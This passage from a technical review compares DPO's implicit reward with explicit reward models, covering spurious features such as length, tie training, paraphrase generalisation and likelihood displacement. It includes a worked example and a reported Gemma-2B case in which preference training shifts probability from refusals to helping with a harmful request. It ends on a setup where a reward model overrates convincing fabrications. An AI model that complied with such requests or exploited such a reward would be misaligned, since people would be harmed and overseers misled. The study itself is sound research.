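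Real comparisons are not a random choice of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, because the verdicts determine $\mu$. Suppose the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of $w$ per unit of quality and nothing for length. Take a pair in which response A is better than B by $D_c$ and longer by $D_s$. If the reward difference is small, A wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{wD_c}{4}$, so the winner's expected extra length is $\tfrac{w}{2}D_cD_s$. Averaging over all pairs gives

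$$\mu_c = \frac{w}{2}\,\Sigma_{cc}, \qquad \mu_s = \frac{w}{2}\,\Sigma_{cs}$$

In the example, $w = 0.8$ gives $\mu_c = 0.4$ and $\mu_s = 0.2$. These values satisfy the condition exactly, so the weight on length is zero.

This result does not depend on the straight-line approximation. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, and a reward of $w$ for quality and zero for length achieves that. In the linear regime, the verdicts need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Any rule based only on quality satisfies the condition, as long as the expected difference in length is proportional to the difference in quality.

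So a correlation between length and quality is not enough to make DPO reward length. "Generically" is correct when applied to all possible combinations of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but verdicts based only on quality can always be the exception. Whether a real model learns to reward length depends on what makes the equality fail.

### What breaks the equality

Annotators may simply like longer answers. A true reward of 0.67 per unit of quality and 0.27 per unit of length would produce the 0.3 row of the table, and DPO would recover exactly these weights. The model would have learned the annotators' preferences correctly, and the fault would be in the verdicts. Moya and colleagues rule this case out in their theory by assuming that changing only spurious features never changes a verdict. But in the main data for their linear experiments, the simulated annotator's verdicts depend on both causal and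 spurious features.

A less obvious cause is that the model may be unable to measure quality accurately. Suppose its internal measure of quality and the response's length each equal the true quality plus independent noise of the same size. Averaging the two gives a better estimate than either alone, so the best predictor of the verdict gives them equal weight, even if annotators care only about quality and judge it perfectly. Likewise, a language model that cannot check whether a proof is valid may predict verdicts better by considering how confident the proof sounds.

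*Selective Tie Learning* uses data of this kind. In its synthetic experiments, the verdicts depend only on a hidden utility, and the model receives ten core features and ten spurious ones that each track this utility with noise. In its hotel task, each hotel's utility includes a random term that the hotel's description omits. Seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building, usually reflect the total utility, so they carry information about the hidden term that price, distance and star rating lack.

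Quality and length may also be impossible to separate. If the better response is longer by the same amount in every pair, the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights, and the formula above fails because its denominator is zero. Moya and colleagues use such a case in an experiment with five items, where the spurious feature always differs along with one of the three causal features. Training from zero weights would split the weight between those two features.

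Even when the equality holds, training may stop too early. At the start of training, each weight moves in proportion to its own $\mu$, so in the 0.2 row length gains weight half as fast as quality. Under the linear equations, the weight on length rises to about 0.15, when the weight on quality is 0.49, and then falls back towards zero. A single pass over the data may end before that fall. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues with verdicts based only on causal features, the total spurious weight rose and then drifted down. Its final value was still high, which they attribute to reward differences that had grown too large for the linear approximation.

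One result from the experiment on sample size remains puzzling. As the paper describes it, the verdicts again depend only on causal features, so training on a large dataset should leave almost no weight on the spurious ones. Yet when the researchers flipped the sign of the spurious features at test time, accuracy levelled off just below 50%. The paper does not explain this, and the method it describes for generating the data does not seem to account for it.

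### An error that more data does not remove

Once a spurious feature has a weight, the harm depends on where the model is used. Let $Q$ be the distribution of comparisons in use, and let $J_Q$ be the average log-probability that the model assigns to the verdicts there. Write $\hat\theta$ for the weights learned from $n$ comparisons, $\theta_{\text{train}}$ for the weights that unlimited training data would give, and $\theta_Q^*$ for the best weights for $Q$. Moya and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts:

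$$J_Q(\theta_Q^*) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^*) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift error}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The estimation error comes from having too few comparisons. The bound on it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a small contribution from regularisation. The shift error does not depend on $n$, so more comparisons from the same source bring $\hat\theta$ closer to $\theta_{\text{train}}$, which may be the wrong target.

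In the 0.3 row of the table, the model's average reward difference in favour of the better response is 0.35. Quality contributes 0.27 of this and length 0.08. If better responses are longer in use by the same amount as in training, the difference stays at 0.35, and the weight on length does no harm. If better and worse responses are equally long, the difference falls to 0.27. If better responses are instead shorter by 0.3, it falls to 0.19.

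Relying on features that merely accompany good answers can improve accuracy while the pattern holds. In the synthetic linear experiment in *Selective Tie Learning*, the model ranked 86.0% of pairs correctly on the training distribution. A remedy that reduced its reliance on spurious features lowered this to 84.2%, because those features carried real information about utility. But the pattern may not last, and tuning can itself break it, since a policy rewarded for length can add words without adding quality.

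Moya and colleagues also tested whether more data helps a small neural network whose inputs mix causal and spurious features in a nonlinear way. Its accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 comparisons to 128,000. The setup strongly favoured the shortcut, because each of the ten causal features measured quality with as much noise as signal, while one of the spurious features tracked it almost perfectly. The experiment shows that a network can keep relying on a strong shortcut even with 64 times as much data, but shortcuts in real preference data may be weaker.

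### Hotels with irrelevant attributes

In a test with a language model, the researchers generated hotel descriptions and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to choose the better of two hotels. A hotel's utility depended on its price, its distance from the destination, its star rating and whether it had the amenities the traveller wanted. Street number, floor, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees had no effect on utility. In the 5,000 training comparisons, however, the researchers computed these seven fields from the utility, so better hotels almost always had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff.

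On new pairs with the same correlation, the model chose correctly 92.25% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74.00% when the seven fields no longer tracked utility and to 64.20% when better hotels had the worse values. (The 74.00% lies below both of the accuracies that the paper gives for its two halves, 74.48% when hotel A was better and 77.81% when hotel B was, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

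The text always included price, distance and rating, and the verdicts always followed utility. But in the training data, a model could do almost as well by using the number of employees as by weighing price against distance, so the loss was nearly the same for both methods. Testing on held-out pairs from the same source could not distinguish the two methods either.

### Supervised training, DPO and KTO with planted patterns

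If DPO picks up such shortcuts, another training method might avoid them. Shuieh and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on nine datasets with planted patterns. In one, correct answers to questions about a document contained an irrelevant date, and incorrect ones did not. In another, every correct answer to a mathematics problem lay between 1 and 5. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They tuned Llama models of three sizes, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and tested the resulting 162 models on broader sets of questions.

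No method did best on every kind of task. On most of the document tasks, supervised training often reached an accuracy of 40% to 48%, while DPO and KTO reached 30% to 34%. On mathematics, DPO and KTO did better, and their accuracy changed little or rose slightly when the pattern became more common. On most tasks with constraints on wording, such as ending every sentence with a particular word, all three methods did badly at both levels.

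These scores reflect both how well a method teaches the task and how well it resists the pattern. DPO and KTO were already ahead on mathematics when only 10% of the examples had the pattern, so they may simply have taught arithmetic better. Supervised training was more accurate on documents, but its accuracy there also fell more sharply as the pattern became more common. Training sets without a planted pattern would have helped to separate the two effects, but the experiment had none.

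Neither method can recognise that a date is irrelevant, but the two will probably fail differently. Supervised training copies the preferred answers, so it reproduces irrelevant dates about as often as they appear there. DPO learns from the difference between the two responses and can exaggerate it, as it did with section headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose supplying that information through the data. Their method, tie training, adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and picks the winner of each pair at random. These pairs are treated like any other comparison in the DPO loss.

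Random verdicts might seem to add only noise, but they push the model towards indifference. If the model gives two tied responses a reward difference of $m$, its average loss over the two possible verdicts is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The average loss is lowest when the difference $m$ is 0, where it equals 0.69. At $m = 2$, the loss is 0.13 when the random verdict agrees with the model and 2.13 when it disagrees, an average of 1.13. Since the responses are equally good, the model can reduce the difference only by giving less weight to spurious features.

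In the two-feature formula, ties leave the numerator alone and increase $\Sigma_{ss}$ in the denominator. If a share $\alpha$ of the training pairs are ordinary comparisons, and the squared length difference in the ties averages $T$, then

$$\Sigma_{ss} \;\text{ becomes }\; \Sigma_{ss} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,T$$

In the 0.3 row, if 30% of the training pairs are ties with $T = 1$, as in the ordinary comparisons, the weight on length falls from 0.27 to 0.17. With $T = 5$, it falls to 0.07, and the weight on quality rises from 0.67 to 0.77. Ties therefore reduce reliance on length much more when their spurious differences are large. For several spurious features, the paper's proof that ties reduce reliance needs an extra stability assumption, which rules out ties that strengthen the pull towards some spurious features while weakening it towards others.

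On the hotel task, Moya and colleagues added near-ties, pairs of hotels with nearly equal utility, until they made up 30% of the training pairs. In the high-contrast version, one hotel had the best possible values in the seven irrelevant fields and the other had the worst. In the low-contrast version, these fields still followed utility, so they differed little between the two hotels.

| Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
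|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| DPO with low-contrast ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| DPO with high-contrast ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Both versions with ties had more training pairs than plain DPO, which could explain part of the improvement, but not the difference of almost ten points between high-contrast and low-contrast ties in the last column.

The model with high-contrast ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed, probably because it still put a small weight on the irrelevant fields. When those fields run exactly opposite to utility, the leftover weight shrinks every difference in score without changing which hotel is ahead. When the fields are random, it can put the wrong hotel ahead when two are close. The middle column is therefore a better measure of the remaining reliance on these fields, and there the ties recovered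 about half of the 18 points that DPO had lost.

Even a small share of ties helps considerably. In a separate series of runs, accuracy with the correlation reversed rose from 64.1% without ties to 75.5% when ties made up a tenth of the training pairs, and to 86.4% when they made up half.

### Choosing the most useful ties

A model learns nothing from a tie if it is already indifferent between the two responses. *Selective Tie Learning* proposes a method based on this observation. The developer first trains a model on the ordinary comparisons, then uses it to score candidate ties, and then trains a new model from the original starting point on the comparisons and the best ties.

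The ideal score is the amount by which a tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. Let $E$ be the average square of the part of the reward difference that comes from spurious features. For a tie with spurious feature difference $d_j$, to which the model gives a reward difference of $m_j$, the predicted reduction in $E$ is

$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \big\rangle$$

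where $N$ is the number of ordinary comparisons. The matrix $K_s$ measures how strongly the DPO loss resists a change in the spurious weights after the other weights have readjusted. The $\tanh$ factor is zero when the model is indifferent and levels off when $m_j$ is large. The last factor captures whether the tie pushes against the model's actual reliance, and it can make $A_j$ negative, so some ties do harm. In the linear model, the researchers added ties one at a time and compared the change in $E$ with the formula. The predictions had the right sign 99.8% of the time.

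This calculation takes a lot of compute for a language model, so they also tried choosing the ties with the largest absolute reward difference $|m_j|$. If the spurious differences follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as in the training data, this is the best rule that uses only reward differences. This rule worked about as well as the full calculation on a new version of the hotel task and better on the emoji task.

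These are accuracies for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a pool of 2,000 ties:

| Test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest difference | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation removed | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

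Without ties, the hotel model scored 73.4% with the correlation removed and 30.5% with it reversed, so adding a quarter of the pool recovered most of the lost accuracy. On emojis, the full pool still left a clear gap in accuracy between the two tests, and it lowered accuracy on the original pattern from 96.1% to 92.6%. In a single run on hotels, the larger Qwen3-4B recovered less completely. With the correlation reversed, its accuracy was 12.7% without ties, 62.6% with 500 selected ties and about 82% with the whole pool.

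On Moya and colleagues' hotel task, training a new model on ties worked better than continuing to train the existing one, though continuing would be more convenient for a developer who discovers a shortcut. With the full pool, continued training raised accuracy with the correlation removed to 86.9%, but the model still used the irrelevant fields. Its average squared reward difference between hotels that differed only in those fields was 32.75, up from 27.38 before any ties. A model trained from scratch scored 95.8%, with a difference of 0.48.

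### Finding true ties

In both tasks, the researchers knew the spurious features because they had planted them. They could make a tie by changing a hotel's irrelevant fields or deleting the diamonds from a response. Neither paper tests the method on ordinary preference data, where nobody has a complete list of spurious features.

If a developer suspects a particular feature, they can create a tie between two equally good answers by changing that feature and keeping the content the same, for instance by removing bullet points. This works less well for length, because a longer version of an answer usually contains something more, which may be useful. Agreement with the user is harder still, because an answer that endorses a false belief is worse than one that corrects it. Useful ties would have to come from questions of taste or opinion.

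Tied answers don't have to be exactly equal in quality. Moya and colleagues simulated ties with small random differences in quality and much larger differences in spurious features, and the model's reliance on the spurious features still fell sharply. But the larger the differences in quality, the more the random verdicts train the model to ignore quality too.

Other methods also build a causal assumption into reward modelling. One adds counterfactual pairs to correct for length, and others penalise length in the training objective or give it a separate part of the reward model. All of these require the developer to name the feature in advance. RRM, a 2025 method for training reward models, avoids this by taking two responses written for other prompts and treating them as tied for the current one, since neither answers it. Such pairs can differ in many spurious features at once. Moya and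 colleagues point out that the pairs also differ in content, so training on them affects the weights on causal features, and the theory of tie training does not cover them.

Developers could also ask annotators to mark responses as equally good. This takes little extra work, but it fails if the ties they mark have the same bias as their other verdicts. Suppose the annotators value one unit of length as much as 0.4 units of quality, as in the 0.3 row of the table. They will then call two responses equal when one is a unit longer and 0.4 units worse. A model with weights of 0.67 on quality and 0.27 on length already gives these responses the same reward, so training on them doesn't change its preference for length. Correcting this preference would require ties from people whose judgement of quality is less affected by length.

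## How the model computes its preference: hidden representations or particular words

Whether a model learns a shortcut depends on both the comparisons and how the model turns a response into a score. RLHF uses a separate reward model, which researchers call an explicit reward model, while DPO uses an implicit reward. The two can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same logistic loss, yet rank new responses differently.

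At each token of a text, a language model produces a hidden representation, a list of numbers (often a few thousand) that summarises the text so far. An explicit reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h_{x,y}$, the representation at the end of the response. The score is written $\langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$, where $u$ holds the learned weights.

An explicit reward model applies the same weights to every response. The implicit reward adds up changes in the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The model computes these probabilities by multiplying the representation before each token by a separate set of weights for every token in its vocabulary, so the implicit reward uses different weights for "yes", "sure" and "certainly".

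### Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit scorers using three models and three datasets. They tested each scorer on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The two kinds did about equally well on the held-out pairs, with the explicit scorer ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit scorer was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments, by 3 points on average and 7 at most.

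| Model and training comparisons | Familiar, explicit | Familiar, implicit | Unfamiliar, explicit | Unfamiliar, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 64.1% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 7B, HH-RLHF | 71.7% | 75.3% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 78.8% | 81.1% | 64.6% | 62.6% |

The other datasets differ from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately. To test new prompts, they trained Gemma 2B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news. To test new responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write the answers. The explicit model did better in both tests. The second test is closer to tuning, when the prompts may stay the same but the responses change.

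The gap also affected what a tuned model wrote. Lin and colleagues tuned Gemma 2B with DPO, had it write several answers to each new prompt, used either the explicit or the implicit scorer to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO again on those pairs. After two such rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit scorer and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

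However, when Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit model on two of the five unfamiliar datasets. It also scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons in chat, safety and reasoning, while the explicit model scored 56.3%.

*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark of how reward models cope with diverse preferences, gives the implicit reward of Tülu 3's 8B DPO model an average score of 55.4. Two explicit reward models, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, average 61.9 and 70.0. But these models were trained on different comparisons, so whether the reward is implicit or explicit may explain little of the difference.

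### What one training step does to an unseen response

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how a gradient step on one training pair changes the score of a response outside that pair. They held the hidden representations fixed, so that training changes only the final weights. For an unseen response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$, the explicit score then changes by

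$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is one minus the predicted chance that the preferred response wins. The score rises if the new response's representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one, as measured by the inner product. The particular words matter only through the representation. If the network represents "sure" much as it represents "yes", then a comparison that favours "yes" over "no" also raises the score of "sure".

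The implicit reward behaves differently, which is clearest with one-word answers. A training step that favours "yes" over "no" changes only the weights for those two words. The probabilities of other words still change, because all the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the model answers "yes" 40% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Up to a common factor, the log-probability of "yes" then rises by 0.7, that of "no" falls by 1.3, and that of every other word falls by 0.3. "Sure" therefore loses as much score as "nope", even though it means the same as "yes".

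With longer answers, a paraphrase can even fall behind its opposite. Each token of the new response now interacts with each token of the two training responses. The strength of an interaction is the inner product of the representations just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[\text{same token}] - p(\bar t) - q(t) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

Here $t$ is the training token, $\bar t$ is the new token, and $p$ and $q$ are the model's next-token distributions at their respective positions. Interactions with the preferred response add to the new response's score, and those with the rejected response subtract from it. The coefficient is always positive when the tokens are the same. When they differ, it tends to be negative if each would have been likely in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms.

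Take a training pair that prefers "In my view, the answer is yes" to "My judgement: no". Consider only the last word of each answer, and suppose the model treats "My response would be" like the first opening and "I lean toward" like the second. After either of the agreeing openings it expects "yes" with probability 50% and "certainly" with 20%, and after either of the disagreeing ones "no" with 50% and "nope" with 20%. The coefficient for "certainly" against "yes" is then

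$$0 - 0.2 - 0.5 + (0.5^2 + 0.2^2) = -0.41$$

so "My response would be certainly" loses score. "Nope" has the same coefficient against "no", but because "no" belongs to the rejected response, the sign flips and "I lean toward nope" gains. Training on agreement has moved the scores of both paraphrases in the wrong direction.

### A theorem for one-token answers

Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can fail completely on unseen words. Their theorem assumes that

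- the hidden representations stay fixed,
- every training response is a single token,
- both scorers are able to fit the training comparisons perfectly, and
- the learning rate is small enough.

The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appear as responses in training. Both scorers eventually rank every training pair correctly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training. All its scores start at zero, and each training step changes the scores of any two unseen tokens, such as "sure" and "nope", by the same amount. Every test pair therefore stays tied, and a tie counts as half correct.

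The explicit model's weights turn towards

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \langle u,\, h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every training pair}$$

After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly. Those could be all of the test pairs or none, depending on whether the representations place unseen good answers on the same side as the good answers in the data.

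Real responses share many words with the training data, so the theorem describes an extreme case. Razin and colleagues also cite Im and Li's proof that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same.

### Reworded answers and new domains

Razin and colleagues first tested the prediction on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers, which were always preferred, and four disagreeing ones. They trained explicit and implicit scorers on four small models, this time updating all the weights. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit scorers were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones were 2.2% accurate on training prompts and 1.9% on new prompts.

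An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so training must have made the implicit reward rank the paraphrases backwards, as in the example above. The result held for several learning rates and values of $\beta$. However, the test is narrow because it uses only two paraphrases on each side, so the same four sentences recur under every prompt.

The second experiment used natural data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained each scorer either on 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons or on 1,000 from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the UltraFeedback test responses. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

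| Test comparisons | UltraFeedback training, explicit | UltraFeedback training, implicit | RewardMATH training, explicit | RewardMATH training, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
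| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models did better than the implicit ones on every version of the UltraFeedback test. But they were already 10.6 points ahead on the original wording, and paraphrasing lowered both scores by about the same amount, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. Translation into French lowered the explicit models' score more, by 10.7 points against 3.0. Razin and colleagues reply, in effect, that the original test already tests rewording, since held-out answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use other words. That is plausible, but if wording explained the whole gap, one would expect further rewording to widen it, and it did not.

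The mathematics results are stronger evidence. After training on RewardMATH, explicit and implicit reward models were equally accurate on held-out pairs, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit models were 98.8% accurate and the implicit models were close to chance. Razin and colleagues count the move from RewardMATH to RewardBench as a change of wording because both sets contain solutions to mathematics problems, though the sets may differ in other ways.

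When the domain changed, the implicit reward often did better than the explicit model. After training on UltraFeedback, it led by 22 points on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and by 8 points on code. When the training data was mathematics and the test was chat, neither scorer did better than chance. Razin and colleagues do not explain the implicit reward's advantage, and it may not be general. Lin and colleagues also trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, with far more comparisons, and their explicit model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code, while the implicit reward scored 71.7%.

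Razin and colleagues also tested other differences between the two scorers. The implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-probability and depends on the representations at every token, while the explicit model uses only the last token's representation. The pattern stayed the same when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, or averaged all the representations in the explicit model.

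A third type of scorer shows the language model a response, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. This scorer handled the paraphrased agreements perfectly and reached 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs after training on RewardMATH. It also relies on a word's probability, but the word is the same for every response, so the weakness seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own words.

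### Whether checking is easier than writing

An earlier explanation is that the implicit reward belongs to a model that also has to write responses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF usually does better than DPO, although the two share an optimum under ideal conditions, because checking a response is often simpler than writing one and networks need less data to learn simpler functions. On this account, RLHF first learns a simple reward model that checks responses, then searches only for policies that score well on it, whereas DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the comparisons.

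Navigating a maze illustrates the difference. To check a route, it is enough to know whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one, a walker needs to know which way to turn at every junction. A language model faces the same problem with each token. If $s$ is the text so far, the ideal probability of the next token $a$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where, leaving out the reference policy,

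$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} e^{r(y)}$$

So the probability of a single token depends on the reward of every response that could follow from it.

In experiments on summarising Reddit posts, Swamy and colleagues found that an explicit reward model was more accurate on held-out pairs than a token-by-token one, and that adding a reference policy, as in DPO, lowered accuracy further. They also used the explicit model to rank new samples from the policy and ran DPO on the best and worst of them. The win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than with ordinary DPO, however much of the preference data they used.

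If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by limiting summaries to two words, and the extra round of training then added only about one point. In a second test, they judged quality by ROUGE-L instead, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Checking then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The extra round brought no gain in this test.

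Reliance on particular words would also explain the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L counts matching words, so an explicit model can gain little from recognising paraphrases. The two-word result fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation better, because Razin and colleagues' theorem concerns the shortest possible answers, and their account gives no obvious reason for the explicit model's advantage to disappear when answers are short.

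Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward can learn to check without learning to write. They prove that it can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

The proof constructs the tuned model by multiplying the reference policy's probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, correct responses become at most about 2.7 times as probable. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the tuned model will still almost never write one, even though its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

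To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to prefer valid Hamiltonian cycles to invalid ones, using 1,000 graphs with ten points each. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point in a graph exactly once and returns to the start. Checking one is easy, but no efficient general method for finding one is known. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit reward model 98.0%. But the model tuned with DPO failed to write a valid cycle for any graph, including those from training.

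This refutes the claim that an implicit reward has to be inaccurate wherever writing is harder than checking, but the difficulty of writing could still lower accuracy in some cases. The theorem proves that a suitable policy exists, but training on a limited number of comparisons may not find it. The task is also unusually well suited to a token-by-token score, because a route can be checked one step at a time by confirming that the next point is connected to the last and still unvisited. The quality of a summary is harder to check step by step.

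The reply also does not contradict Swamy and colleagues' main claim, which concerns the quality of the tuned policy. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing good answers may explain why models tuned with DPO do worse than those tuned with RLHF. Their experiment produced a model that could recognise good answers but not write them. However, it is hard to tell how much the model's writing had improved, because they drew only one sample per graph. A random ordering of ten points follows a given cycle about once in 180,000 attempts, so a model ten times more likely than chance to succeed would still probably fail on all 1,200 graphs.

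### A falling loss that leaves the order unchanged

Chen and colleagues, who found that DPO rarely makes the better response of a wrongly ranked pair the more probable one, also prove how far the loss must fall before it does. If the reference policy makes the worse response $e^c$ times as probable as the better one, the better response becomes at least as probable only once

$$L_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

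In their data, $c$ was in the hundreds for some pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 100$, the loss on the pair must fall from 0.69 at the start to about 0.00005. Pairs that were hard to correct tended to have longer responses.

Sometimes even perfect training should not reverse the order. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the better response, the ideal policy of both DPO and RLHF satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

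With $\beta = 0.1$, a 73% majority multiplies the ratio by about $e^{10}$. If $c = 30$, the worse response should stay ahead, and even a 95% majority would not quite reverse the order.

This limit explains little of the poor ranking that Chen and colleagues observed. On one validation set, Zephyr 7B DPO gave the better response the higher probability in 42% of pairs, while perfect optimisation would typically have achieved 99%. After correction for length, the figures were 54% and 98%. Perfect optimisation is a somewhat artificial standard, because it requires an infinite difference in reward when all annotators agree on a pair. In the runs that Chen and colleagues tracked, ranking accuracy did not improve substantially until long after the model had begun to overfit.

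### When the preferred response becomes less probable

When DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response itself, researchers call it likelihood displacement. The danger lies in where the lost probability goes.

Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and the model gives a polite refusal 45% of the time, a blunt refusal 45% of the time, and help the other 10%. The only training pair prefers the polite refusal to the blunt one. Suppose also that the model can adjust only one thing, how strongly it refuses, which is 0 for helping, 1 for the polite refusal and 2 for the blunt one. Training then favours weaker refusals. If it multiplies each response's probability by $e^{-2}$ per unit of strength and rescales, the result is:

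| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (preferred) | 45% | 36% |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | 45% | 5% |
| Help with the harmful request | 10% | 59% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60 and the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the model now usually helps. It has extrapolated from the difference between the two responses. Geng and colleagues' model did the same when it learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.

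Something similar happens in real models. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case from earlier work by Razin with other co-authors. Gemma-2B-it initially refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but after DPO it could comply because training had moved probability away from refusals.

Displacement seems most likely when the two responses in a pair are similar, as *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) notes in its account of earlier theory. The relevant similarity is in how the model represents the responses, and a human reader may not see it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) examined single gradient steps and found that, when responses were unrelated, a step raised the probability of the preferred response, lowered that of the rejected one and barely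 affected others. When responses were related, the effects spread between them. The paper suggests that this "semantic spillover" may cause displacement, because a step that lowers the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of a similar preferred response.

The problem also occurs in models that answer questions about images. *ACPO* (2026) found that the implicit reward of preferred responses rose at first during DPO, then declined markedly after step 1,000. Under the paper's own method, which directs most of the training pressure at the rejected response, the preferred response's reward rose by about 8.5 and stayed there. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's objective with other measures of distance, chosen to stop the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses from sinking towards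 zero.

However, Song and colleagues' example with three responses showed that keeping the preferred response probable is not always the right goal. A fall in its probability is therefore a reason to check what the model now writes instead.

Developers have a practical reason to keep using implicit rewards despite these weaknesses. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) explains that an implicit reward can be split into a score for each token or step, so it can guide reinforcement learning within a response without labels for individual steps. An explicit model that scores only whole responses doesn't provide these finer scores. But if the implicit reward depends too heavily on particular words, the token scores probably do too.

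## What happens as optimisation moves the model away from the compared responses

Developers check a reward model, or DPO's implicit reward, on existing responses. Tuning then pushes the model towards responses that score as highly as possible, which are unlike most of those in the check. A reward can therefore be accurate on average and still lead to poor responses when a model is tuned to maximise it.

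Suppose that one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses is a convincing fabrication. Its true reward is −5, but the reward model gives it a score of 5. The model scores every other response exactly right, and the rewards of those responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This reward model ranks 99.98% of random pairs correctly, and its scores have a correlation of 0.995 with the true rewards. Best-of-N sampling gives these averages:

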